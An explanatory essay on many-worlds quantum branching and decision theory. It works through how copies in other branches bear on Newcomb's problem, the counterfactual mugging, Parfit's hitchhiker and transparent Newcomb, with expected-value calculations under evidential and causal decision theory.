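# Copies of oneself in other quantum branches and reflective consistency in decision theory

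## What is a same-history copy in another branch?

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that when a measurement has several possible results, all of them occur, each in its own course of events, or branch. Suppose a physicist, Ana, measures an electron's spin along the vertical axis, after preparing the electron so that the textbook rules make "up" and "down" equally likely. If the interpretation is true, there are now two people who remember making the measurement, one who read "up" and one who read "down". Both have Ana's childhood and her handwriting, and neither has a better claim to be the woman who walked into the laboratory that morning.

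A same-history copy of a person is someone in another branch whose past is identical to hers up to the event that separated the branches. Such copies come up in decision theory, the study of which act an agent should choose given what she believes and wants. In several of its thought experiments, a coin is tossed, the agent sees one result, and her payoff depends on what she would have done after seeing the other. These experiments test whether a theory of choice is reflectively consistent, meaning that its followers would never want to replace it with a different one. If the coin is a quantum device, a copy of the agent really did see the other result. Whether that copy matters to the agent's choice depends on what sort of thing the copy is, which takes some physics to explain.

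### One past, two successors

Before the measurement, quantum theory describes the electron by a superposition: the "up" state multiplied by one number plus the "down" state multiplied by another. These numbers are amplitudes. Textbooks traditionally add that a measurement collapses the sum to one of its terms. Hugh Everett, in 1957, left the collapse out and let the ordinary equation of motion cover the dial and the experimenter as well. Wallace (2025), in *The minimalism of many worlds*, follows the steps: the electron becomes entangled with the device, the device goes into a superposition of readings, and whoever looks at it goes into a superposition too. For Ana the result is

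a × (electron up, Ana reads "up") + b × (electron down, Ana reads "down").

The equation deletes neither term. Each term's branch weight is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, which is a² or b² when the amplitudes are real, and the weights add up to one. In Ana's experiment both weights are 1/2. If she had prepared amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the weights would have been 0.36 and 0.64, and both successors would still exist and feel equally real.

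Ana has many successors, but each of them traces back to only one earlier Ana. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised 2026), the physicist Lev Vaidman concludes that "Which of them will I be?" is a meaningless question for Ana beforehand, because she will correspond to each of them. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, similarly argues that someone who knows all the physics has no further fact to learn about which successor is "really" her.

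People confuse a person's relation to her successors after a split with the successors' relation to each other. A commenter on the forum post *MWI, copies and probability* distinguishes whether a person before a split cares about her two successors from whether one successor cares about the other. Ana's concern for her successors looks a lot like ordinary prudence. It's much less obvious what the Ana who read "up" (Ana-up) owes to Ana-down, or could learn from her, and the decision problems exploit this relation between successors.

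### Why the branches go their own way

A superposition doesn't by itself amount to two separate courses of events. An interferometer splits a beam of particles along two paths, then recombines the paths and sends the particles to two detectors, A and B. If either path is blocked, each detector fires half the time. With both paths open and the apparatus suitably tuned, as Wallace points out, detector A can fire every time, or never, because the two terms of the superposition interfere. If every particle simply took one path or the other, A should still fire half the time.

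To make Ana's two versions interfere, somebody would have to bring them back into step together with everything that carries a trace of the result, including the air in the room and the light that left the dial. Decoherence is the process that makes this hopeless in practice. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, describes the environment as constantly measuring the system and recording the answer. The average value of anything one might later measure on Ana and her electron then has three parts:

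a² × (its value in the "up" branch) + b² × (its value in the "down" branch) + (an interference term proportional to the overlap between the two environmental records).

The overlap ranges from one, when the surroundings carry no trace of which result occurred, to zero, when they carry a perfect record. Each stray particle that bounces off the dial multiplies the overlap by a factor below one. If that factor were 0.99, a thousand particles would reduce the overlap to about 0.00004, and ten thousand would reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This leaves a weighted average over two histories, each running as though the other were absent.

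Quantum theory is linear, meaning that its equation of motion acts on each term of a sum separately, so what one successor does afterwards doesn't affect the other's branch. If Ana-up burns her notes instead of filing them, the first term changes, but the second term, with its weight b², stays exactly as it was.

The physicist Joseph Polchinski showed that in a nonlinear variant of quantum mechanics due to Steven Weinberg, an observer in one branch can signal to the version of herself in another. In his example, she measures the spin of an ion. In the "up" branch she does nothing, and in the "down" branch she either flips the spin or leaves it alone. The odds for a later measurement in the "up" branch then depend on what she did in the "down" branch. Polchinski called this an "Everett phone". *Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes* analyzes the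 same four histories without the nonlinear terms and finds that, once the histories decohere, the probabilities in one branch don't depend on the alternatives in the other, so she can't signal this way.

*Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (2026) presents a protocol for passing information between branches under strictly linear dynamics, given "sufficient global control". This is control over the whole superposition, which an observer inside one branch doesn't have. Vaidman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a comparable superhuman experimenter who can make people interfere as though they were photons. If one of Ana's successors had half the weight of the other, this experimenter could ensure that the lower-weight successor had no future containing a certain later result, but he couldn't do the same to the higher-weight one. According to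 the entry, such feats are far beyond foreseeable technology. The usual decision problems include no one with this kind of control, so nothing Ana-up does after the split makes any difference to Ana-down.

### Weight without number

Speaking of "the" copy is a simplification. Deliberate experiments cause branching, but so do radiation striking a cell and any chaotic process, such as the weather. These processes have no natural level of detail at which to count branches. The number of branches depends on how finely the events are described, and Wallace concludes that "how many branches are there?" has no answer. The combined weight of all branches with some large-scale feature is still well defined. For example, the branches in which tomorrow is sunny can have a combined weight of 0.7 even though there is no definite number of them. Strictly speaking, Ana-down is a collection of slightly different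 people with a combined weight of 1/2, and an argument that begins by counting one copy for each outcome needs to be restated in terms of weights.

Weight also stands in for probability. In Vaidman's illustration, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill. While she sleeps, assistants carry her to room A or room B depending on the result of a quantum measurement, with weights 1/3 and 2/3. When she wakes with her eyes shut, she may know everything about the quantum state of the universe and still not know which room she is in, which philosophers call self-locating uncertainty. Vaidman postulates that she should give room A a probability of 1/3, equal to its weight. According to the entry, it is highly controversial whether this really explains probability in a theory where everything happens. The philosopher Simon Saunders has recently tried to derive the same rule from the single axiom that no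 action in a parallel world can change an event's probability. One can use the weights as probabilities to compute expected payoffs without settling this dispute.

However that dispute is resolved, the sleepers in rooms A and B of the sleeping-pill case have the same past, but they have the same evidence only until they open their eyes.

### Duplicates, simulations and merely possible selves

A machine in Ana's laboratory could scan her and build a second Ana in the next room, or a large enough universe could contain a molecule-for-molecule match of her somewhere else. Either duplicate would be in Ana's own branch, and the one in the next room could walk in and talk to her. Unlike branches, duplicates can be counted. The distant duplicate, however exact, would have had her own childhood on her own planet, whereas Ana-up and Ana-down share a single childhood.

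Saunders disputed that last point in 2010, arguing that branches diverge, meaning that they are distinct from the beginning and merely alike until the measurement. Ana-up and Ana-down would then have two matching pasts, and they would look much more like distant duplicates. Vaidman objects that nothing in the mathematics of quantum theory corresponds to diverging worlds, and Saunders's later work does without them. Comparing branch copies with distant duplicates also reveals a conflict in people's values. Wei Dai, commenting on *MWI, copies and probability*, noticed that many people seem to value extra copies in other quantum branches, place no value on copies that are merely far away, and think that the two kinds should count equally. They can't consistently hold all three views.

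A simulation is also different from a same-history copy. A predictor might forecast Ana's choice by running a detailed model of her on a computer, and the model might have all her memories. Wallace suggests that one mark of a simulation is dependency. Real tigers interact with the computer, not with the simulated tiger, which lasts only as long as the computer keeps running. Ana-down doesn't depend on anything in Ana-up's branch in this way, and would carry on if every machine there were switched off. (Wallace raises the point against people who say that the quantum state merely simulates a world. He answers that they can say this of other branches only by assuming from the start that our own is made of something else.) The simulated Ana's choice also affects what the real Ana gets, because the predictor uses it to decide whether to fill a box. If the model is good enough, Ana may wonder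 whether she is the simulated one, which is a separate puzzle.

In some cases, the copy who sees the other result doesn't exist in any branch. Suppose Ana uses the millionth digit of pi instead of the electron, with an even digit counting as "up" and an odd one as "down". She hasn't looked it up, so for all she knows it could be either. But the digit is the same in every branch, so if she reads "up", nobody anywhere with her past has correctly read "down". Decision theorists call this a logical coin. Participants in the forum discussion illustrate the difference with a grenade. If a pseudorandom number controls the detonator and the grenade doesn't explode, it was never going to, though nobody knew that. With a quantum detonator, a grenade that doesn't explode in this branch has exploded in another and killed its target there. If many-worlds is false and measurements do collapse the state,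 a quantum coin is like a logical coin in the respect that matters here, because the other result happens to no one.

Even if merely possible worlds exist, as the philosopher David Lewis held, they differ from branches. Wallace pictures Lewis's worlds as a stack of slabs with no force acting between them, so no inhabitant of one could get evidence about another. Branches are parts of one quantum state, share a past, and could in principle interfere. Each has a weight that anyone can compute from the state. Lewis also admits every logically possible world, including those with entirely different physics, whereas the quantum state contains far fewer worlds.

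### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example for distinguishing what an act causes from what it indicates, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

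| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. For an act A and possible states of the world S,

EDT value of A = sum over S of P(S given A) × u(A and S),

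where u is the worth of the outcome to the agent. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act can't cause. In the version David Lewis gave it in 1981,

CDT value of A = sum over K of P(K) × u(A and K),

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. The only difference that matters here is that the first formula lets the probabilities vary with the act and the second doesn't.

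Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let u be the sum in dollars. EDT gives:

- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000.
- Two boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff $799,000 higher than taking both. With these payoffs, it would recommend one box at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

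For CDT, write p for the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Her act can't alter the contents, so p is the same in both rows:

- One box: p × 1,000,000.
- Two boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

In CDT's calculation, taking both boxes wins by exactly $1,000 whatever p is, so the predictor's 90% accuracy doesn't affect the result. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows where the EDT and CDT calculations differ. The agent's disposition is a common cause of her choice and the predictor's forecast. EDT conditions on the choice, which is evidence about the disposition and therefore about the forecast. CDT treats the choice as though someone had set it from outside, which cuts its link to the disposition, so the choice gives no evidence about what is in the box.

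Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without settling it. One-boxers point out that people who take one box mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an argument for taking both. Suppose a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent knows this before she hears the advice, so she seems to have no reason to act against it.

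EDT and CDT disagree in the same way when the correlated party is a copy of the agent rather than a predictor. Suppose two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent. In the chapter's version, a prisoner who confesses gets 5 years if the other confesses and none if the other stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent gets 8 years if the other confesses and 1 if the other stays silent. Each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice she does. By EDT's formula, her expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent, so under EDT she should stay silent. Under CDT she should confess, because confessing shortens her sentence by 3 years if the other confesses and by 1 year if the other stays silent.

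The other prisoner's choice helps determine how long the agent spends in jail, but Ana-down's choice doesn't affect Ana-up's payoffs if Ana-up is offered an ordinary bet in her own branch, with no predictor involved, and cares only about what happens in that branch. Both formulas then give each act the same value whatever Ana-down does. Anyone who thinks the copy matters to the decision has to say what has been added to the case and where it enters the formulas.

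Is there any fact about the copy, such as what she saw, chose or was paid, that would make one act best for an agent like Ana-up if it were true and a different act best if it were false? A fact might do this in three ways. The first is through causation, if a chain of effects links the agent's act to the copy or the copy's act to the agent's payoff, perhaps by way of a predictor. The second is through evidence. Two people who were one person a minute ago may well choose alike, so the choice of one may be evidence of what the other chose, or of what a predictor forecast about both, and EDT's conditional probabilities would reflect this. The third is through concern. The agent may care what happens to the copy for the copy's own sake, in which case u already takes the copy's fortunes into account.

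## How is a reflective consistency problem set up?

An ordinary bet gives Ana-up no reason to think about Ana-down, because nothing Ana-down does changes what Ana-up wins. The problems that test reflective consistency add a predictor who pays the agent in one situation according to what she would do in another. The other situation doesn't have to be real. In the simplest versions, there is only one world and the coin lands one way, so nobody sees the other result. These versions are easier to understand, so they come before the ones with copies.

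### The four parts

A problem of this kind has four parts:

1. An earlier time at which the agent can rank policies. A policy is a rule, fixed before any evidence arrives, that says what to do in each situation she might face. To rank policies she needs a probability for each situation.
2. An event, such as a coin toss, that gives her information.
3. A choice that she makes knowing the result.
4. Payoffs that depend on what she would do in a situation that may not be the actual one, usually because a predictor has forecast it.

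The fourth part causes the trouble. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability q, and a policy consists of an act h for heads and an act t for tails. In an everyday problem, the policy's value is

q × (payoff on heads from h) + (1 − q) × (payoff on tails from t).

Each act appears in only one term, so the agent gets the best total by choosing the best act for each result. She would choose the same act after seeing that result. For example, someone who plans to carry an umbrella if it rains has no reason to drop the plan when the rain starts.

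Now let a predictor make the heads payoff depend on what she would do on tails:

q × (payoff on heads from h and t) + (1 − q) × (payoff on tails from t).

The act t now affects both terms. An agent who has seen tails no longer counts the heads term, and the best t for the remaining term may not be the best t for the sum.

In the simplest case, the agent makes a choice only if the coin lands tails, when she can pay a cost c or refuse. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her a benefit b if she would have paid on tails. If the predictor never errs and the probability of heads is q, the policy of paying is worth q × b − (1 − q) × c, and the policy of refusing is worth 0. With a fair coin, paying is the better policy whenever b is larger than c. But once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −c, so refusing is the better act however large b is.

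### Dynamic and reflective consistency

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) uses two notions to describe this kind of conflict. One is dynamic consistency, a term that goes back to Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s. An agent is dynamically consistent if her decision algorithm is "invariant under translation in time", so that she makes the same decision whether she makes it early or late.

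His example of someone who fails the test comes from the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in people's choices between gambles. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. But a 34% chance of playing the 33/34 gamble is a 33% chance of $2,500. Suppose that at noon somebody rolls a hundred-sided die and ends the game if it shows more than 34. If the game continues, a switch determines at 12:05 whether the player gets the $2,400 or the gamble. The switch starts at $2,400. Before noon, a person with these preferences will pay a penny to move it to the gamble. If the game continues after the roll, she will pay another penny to move it back, which leaves her two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

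Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes her later self would decide differently. The reverse doesn't hold, since a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem is arguably dynamically consistent but reflectively inconsistent. She prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 today, tomorrow and when she is standing in front of the boxes, so her preferences between outcomes never flip as they do in the Allais case. But suppose she learns about the problem before the predictor examines her, and the predictor is practically infallible. Rewriting herself to take one box would cause the predictor to put in the million. She therefore expects $1,000,000 if she rewrites herself and $1,000 if she doesn't, so by CDT's own calculation she should stop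 following CDT for this problem.

EDT has a matching difficulty. In a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter gives each subject one of two sodas at random. One soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other an unconscious desire for vanilla. Subjects who drank the chocolate soda get $1,000,000 at the end, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Of the people who chose either flavor, 90% had drunk the matching soda. Facing the ice cream, an EDT agent calculates:

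- Chocolate: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000.
- Vanilla: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000.

So she eats chocolate. If she could bind herself to a flavor before drinking, her decision would not be evidence about which soda she would get. Vanilla would then be worth 500,000 + 1,000 = 501,000 and chocolate 500,000, so she would bind herself to vanilla.

Yudkowsky argues that this is dynamic inconsistency, since a subject who eats vanilla gets the same payoff whether she decided on it last week or a second ago. An evidential theorist can answer that the early and late decisions aren't the same, because only the late one is evidence about the soda. A causal theorist can say something similar about Newcomb's problem, where only an early resolution causes the million to be there. Yudkowsky would reject both replies by treating decisions as the same if they lead to the same outcome, although he concedes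 that he hasn't yet argued for this standard. Much of the later argument about these problems depends on this disagreement.

Reflective inconsistency does not always count against a theory. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Any agent who could rewrite herself to choose this way should do so, but that is no objection to weighing consequences. He therefore limits the test to problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how she decides it. He thinks Newcomb's problem qualifies, because the predictor rewards anyone who takes one box, whatever the reason. The causal theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978, in defense of taking both boxes, that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality,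 then irrational people will get rich.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the clearest example of the four-part construction. A predictor whom Ana knows to be honest tells her that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the predictor is asking her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had forecast that she would hand over the $100 on tails. Ana had never heard of this arrangement until now.

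Nesov adds a postscript to rule out two easy reasons for paying. The coin is deterministic, so even under the many-worlds interpretation it lands tails in all but a negligible share of the branch weight. Ana will also never meet the predictor again, so she can't gain anything by building a reputation.

From the standpoint of the time before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = +4,950.
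- Refuse if asked: 0.

After the coin has landed tails, the two acts are worth:

- Pay: −100.
- Refuse: 0.

Paying is still the better policy under much less favorable assumptions. The chance of heads only has to exceed about 1% if the predictor is perfect, and the predictor only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time if the coin is fair.

Under CDT, Ana should refuse. She is certain that the coin landed tails, and in that case handing over the money would only make her $100 poorer.

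EDT also recommends that Ana refuse, which may be surprising, since it recommends the costly act in the original Newcomb's problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) condition EDT's probabilities on what the agent has observed as well as on her act. In Newcomb's problem the agent hasn't seen inside the opaque box, so taking one box can still be evidence that the million is there. Ana already knows that the coin landed tails, so for her the probability of heads is zero whatever she does. Her paying would still be evidence of what the predictor forecast, but the forecast affects her winnings only if the coin lands heads.

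Both theories would have recommended a policy of paying if applied before the toss and the forecast. A CDT agent could then have caused a favorable forecast by making herself a payer, and an EDT agent would have been glad to learn that she was one. Both agents would therefore have wanted to replace their own algorithms, which makes both theories reflectively inconsistent in this problem. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (2009), Yudkowsky gives a version with $1,000 at stake on one side and $1,000,000 on the other, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,500. He calls paying the only reflectively consistent answer because an agent who expected many such problems would rewrite herself to pay, though Ana expects no more of them in Nesov's version. He also admits that he has no general theory that gives this answer.

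Commenters on Nesov's post make good, short arguments for both sides. One asks the reader to imagine that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had told Ana she wouldn't get the $10,000 because she would have refused to pay $100 on tails. Ana would then wish she were the kind of person who pays, and that kind of person pays when asked. Another commenter answers that the coin has already landed, so Ana no longer has an even chance of winning $10,000, and paying $100 won't bring it back. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake; they disagree because the first is assessing Ana's policy and the second is assessing her act.

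A third commenter challenges the policy calculation itself by imagining a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse to pay Nesov's. Let p be the probability, before Ana meets either predictor, that she will meet the rival. Paying is then worth (1 − p) × 4,950 and refusing is worth p × 10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Ana has in fact met Nesov's predictor and not the rival, but she learned that along the way, just as she learned how the coin fell. A participant in the same discussion objects that if she may use the first piece of information, it isn't obvious why she should ignore the second. The value of +$4,950 assumes an "earlier time" at which Ana knows which predictor she meets but not how the coin falls.

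None of the three ways a copy could bear on Ana's choice applies here. Her act has no effect on what happens on heads. It gives her no evidence about a prize she could still win. And since the postscript leaves essentially no branch in which the coin landed heads, there is nobody there for her to care about. If she still has a reason to pay, it has to come from what the predictor would have done. A quantum coin would put a real Ana in the heads branch, and whether that changes the answer is a separate question.

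### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Two better-known problems are built the same way but put the agent in a more comfortable position when she chooses. The older one is in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), where Parfit imagines that his car has broken down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver will take him home for a reward that he can't pay until they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he can't sincerely promise to pay, and he spends the night in the desert.

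Parfit considers the objection that he could decide to keep the promise, given how much better off this would make him. He answers that people can't decide to do what they know they won't do. If he could decide to pay, he would already have to be a different sort of person.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a harsher version. The agent is dying, the price is $1,000, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. They pair it with Gary Drescher's 2006 variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A.

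The words "on seeing both boxes full" are necessary. Suppose the predictor had to forecast what the agent would actually do, and the agent was determined to take both boxes if B was full and only B if it was empty. Then the forecast would be wrong whatever the predictor put in B. Forecasting what the agent would do in one specified situation avoids this problem.

The values below assume that the driver and the predictor with the transparent boxes are each 99% accurate, that the predictor in the mugging is perfect, and that an agent who finds box B empty takes the $1,000.

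| Problem | What the agent knows when she chooses | Value of the policy of giving up the money | Value of the policy of keeping it | Cost of giving it up now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed tails, so she won't get the $10,000 | +$4,950 | $0 | $100 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is safe in the city | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | Box B holds $1,000,000 | +$990,010 | +$11,000 | $1,000 |

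In all three cases CDT and EDT recommend that she keep the money. CDT does so by the familiar argument for taking both boxes. EDT does so because the agent has already seen what her act might otherwise have been evidence about. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full, and they find it alarming that a theory of rational choice should make its followers avoid free information.

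Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that paying the driver and leaving the $1,000 are exactly equivalent, so anyone who would do one should do the other. Many people feel that they should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing is responsible, since the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who had saved her life, and nobody feels much loyalty to a predictor. That seems plausible, but if so, the feeling that one should pay the driver is weak support for a general theory, because some of it may just be gratitude.

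The equivalence doesn't extend to the mugging. The hitchhiker who pays is alive, very probably because she is someone who pays, and the agent who leaves the $1,000 gets a million. In the mugging, only someone who has already lost the toss has to pay, and she would have benefited from her willingness to pay only if she had won. Someone could consistently pay the driver because payers tend to do better in the life they actually have, and still refuse to pay Nesov's predictor.

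### What a promise made beforehand changes

Nesov mentions an obvious solution for someone who hears about the game before the coin toss. She can sign a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if the predictor asks for $100 and she refuses. If the coin then lands tails, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs her $1,000. CDT and EDT both recommend signing the contract and then paying if asked.

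But the contract gets this result by changing the payoffs, and nobody disputes that losing $100 is better than losing $1,000. A resolution she couldn't break would instead leave her with no choice after the toss, so there would be no decision for a theory to evaluate. Neither device settles what Ana should do, since she made no promise and hadn't heard of the game until the coin had landed.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it's rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Otherwise, they say, agents have to foresee each problem and use resources to prepare for it, when they could get the same result without preparing if they were disposed to act that way anyway. A causal theorist can reply that the promise and the later act have different effects. A promise made before the forecast helps cause a good forecast, while the payment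 comes afterwards and causes only the loss of $100. So a reason for making the promise isn't automatically a reason for paying without having made one.

The power to bind oneself can do harm, as in a two-stage game that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. An opaque box holds $100 if an infallible predictor forecast that the agent would take it alone, and a transparent box is empty. She can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. She must then bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

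On one version of CDT, an agent who makes these choices one at a time takes one box, bets on the predictor and collects $125. If she has to fix both choices together, she can't settle on that plan. If she were sure she would follow it, she would also be sure that the $100 was in the box, and she would then prefer to take both boxes and bet against the predictor, for $175. The only plan she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which has an expected payoff of $125 or $25 depending on the forecast. Schwarz concludes that she shouldn't bind her later choice, even if she can. In his game, no outside news arrives between the two choices, and he limits his principles of dynamic consistency to cases like that. In the mugging, Ana learns the result of the toss in between, so she can refuse to pay without violating any of these principles.

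Philosophers also disagree about whether disasters count against a decision rule if it leads agents to them only when they can't bind themselves to future choices. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that they don't. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

Parfit thinks the self-interest theory survives his desert case. Under the theory, he should become trustworthy if he can, because that would be better for him, but keeping the promise once he is home would be irrational. He sees no contradiction, because the theory's aim is that his life go well, and it does not include being rational as a further aim. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory to justify its own use, and they count it against CDT that, by CDT's own standard, its followers should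 abandon it before the next such problem. If Parfit is right, a theory can fail to justify its own use and still be correct about what to do when the coin has landed tails.

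## Does a quantum coin change whether the agent should pay?

Suppose the predictor in Nesov's mugging tosses a quantum coin instead of a deterministic one, and heads and tails each have a branch weight of 1/2. If many-worlds is true, Ana-down sees tails, and the predictor asks her for $100. Ana-up sees heads, and she gets $10,000 if the predictor forecast that Ana would pay on tails. As before, Ana knew nothing about the arrangement until the coin had landed.

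The forum thread *When would an agent do something different as a result of* began with a complaint that nobody could name a decision that depends on whether many-worlds is true. One reply offers this case, with £1 and £100 at stake. According to the reply, a CDT agent would never pay, and some other agents would pay only if they believed in many worlds. We can check both claims with the formulas for CDT and EDT once we know how the predictor makes its forecast.

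### When the predictor makes its forecast

The predictor might study Ana before the toss and write its forecast on a slip of paper. When the coin lands, the slip branches along with everything else in the room, so Ana-up's branch and Ana-down's branch each contain a slip with the same forecast.

The predictor could also wait until after the toss. In the heads branch, it could then build a model of Ana from a scan it took that morning, show the model a coin that has landed tails, and see whether the model hands over the money.

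Ana-down's payment has no effect on the heads branch in either case. If the predictor wrote its forecast before the toss, the payment comes too late to affect it. If the predictor works from a model in the heads branch, the payment happens in a different branch, and branches can't affect each other. The payment and the forecast are still correlated, because both depend on the sort of person Ana was just before the toss.

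### If only her own branch counts

With own-branch values, the only money that matters to Ana-down is the money that changes hands in the tails branch:

- Pay: −100.
- Refuse: 0.

CDT and EDT both recommend that Ana-down refuse, because refusing leaves her $100 richer than paying, just as in a single world. If the predictor is good, paying would be evidence that Ana-up has just become $10,000 richer. But Ana-down doesn't care how rich Ana-up is, so this evidence can't affect her choice under either theory.

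People who take many-worlds seriously don't always care about other branches. Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes* recommends treating people on different branches as distinct, even if they descend from the same person. A participant in *Assuming MWI under what decision theories are you obligated* reports that the physicist Sean Carroll warns against worrying about branches that split off in the past.

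Before the toss, the same concern for only her own branch would have led Ana to favor a policy of paying, because both successor branches were in its future. Weighting their winnings equally, she would have valued the policy at +4,950. After the toss, "her own branch" includes only one of those successors, so Ana-down no longer favors paying.

Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, argues that a change like this need not be irrational. He is replying to Wallace, who proposed an axiom of "diachronic consistency" for rational agents in a branching world. Under the axiom, if at least one of an agent's successors prefers one follow-up gamble to another, and none has the opposite preference, the agent must share that preference beforehand. Finkelstein responds that an agent who ranks gambles by branch weight has to care about the weights of the branches ahead, but her successors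 won't. He asks whether the reader even knows the weight of the branch they inhabit.

In the quantum mugging, Ana can want Ana-down to pay, and Ana-down can refuse, without either of them violating Wallace's axiom. Ana-down would prefer Ana to have been someone who refuses, while Ana-up would prefer her to have been someone who pays. Because her successors disagree, the axiom doesn't require Ana to prefer either policy.

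### If both branches count

With all-branch values, Ana-down counts the money in each branch in proportion to its weight:

u = 0.5 × (money in the tails branch) + 0.5 × (money in the heads branch).

The second 0.5 is the weight of the heads branch, not the probability that her coin landed heads, which is zero now that she has seen tails. In a single world, seeing tails removes the $10,000 from EDT's calculation, but in many worlds Ana-down only learns which branch she is in. She has no reason to think the heads branch has disappeared or lost weight.

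If the predictor is perfect, Ana-up gets the prize if Ana-down pays and gets nothing if she refuses. EDT's values are:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950.
- Refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.

So EDT recommends paying. For CDT, let p be Ana-down's probability that the predictor forecast payment. As in Newcomb's problem, p is the same for both acts:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × p × 10,000 = 5,000p − 50.
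- Refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × p × 10,000 = 5,000p.

Refusing wins by a weighted $50 whatever p is. A CDT agent may care about Ana-up as much as about herself, and be nearly certain that Ana-up is rich, but she will still see no point in paying for a prize that her payment can't affect. (This assumes that Ana-down is sure she isn't the predictor's model of Ana.)

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for EDT to recommend paying. Suppose it is right with probability r, whichever choice Ana-down makes. Then EDT's values are:

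- Pay: 5,000r − 50.
- Refuse: 5,000 × (1 − r).

Paying is better when 5,000 × (2r − 1) is more than 50, that is, when r is above 0.505. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, paying is worth 4,450 and refusing is worth 500. At 50.5% both are worth 2,475, and below that EDT recommends refusing. The policy of paying had the same threshold in the single-world mugging, because someone ranking policies before the toss adds up the same terms, with probabilities of 1/2 in place of branch weights.

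Accuracy is slightly misleading if the predictor's two error rates differ. A predictor that forecasts payment for everybody is right about every person who pays, but Ana-up then gets her $10,000 even if Ana-down refuses. EDT recommends paying only if the probability of a forecast of payment is more than one percentage point higher given that Ana-down pays than given that she refuses.

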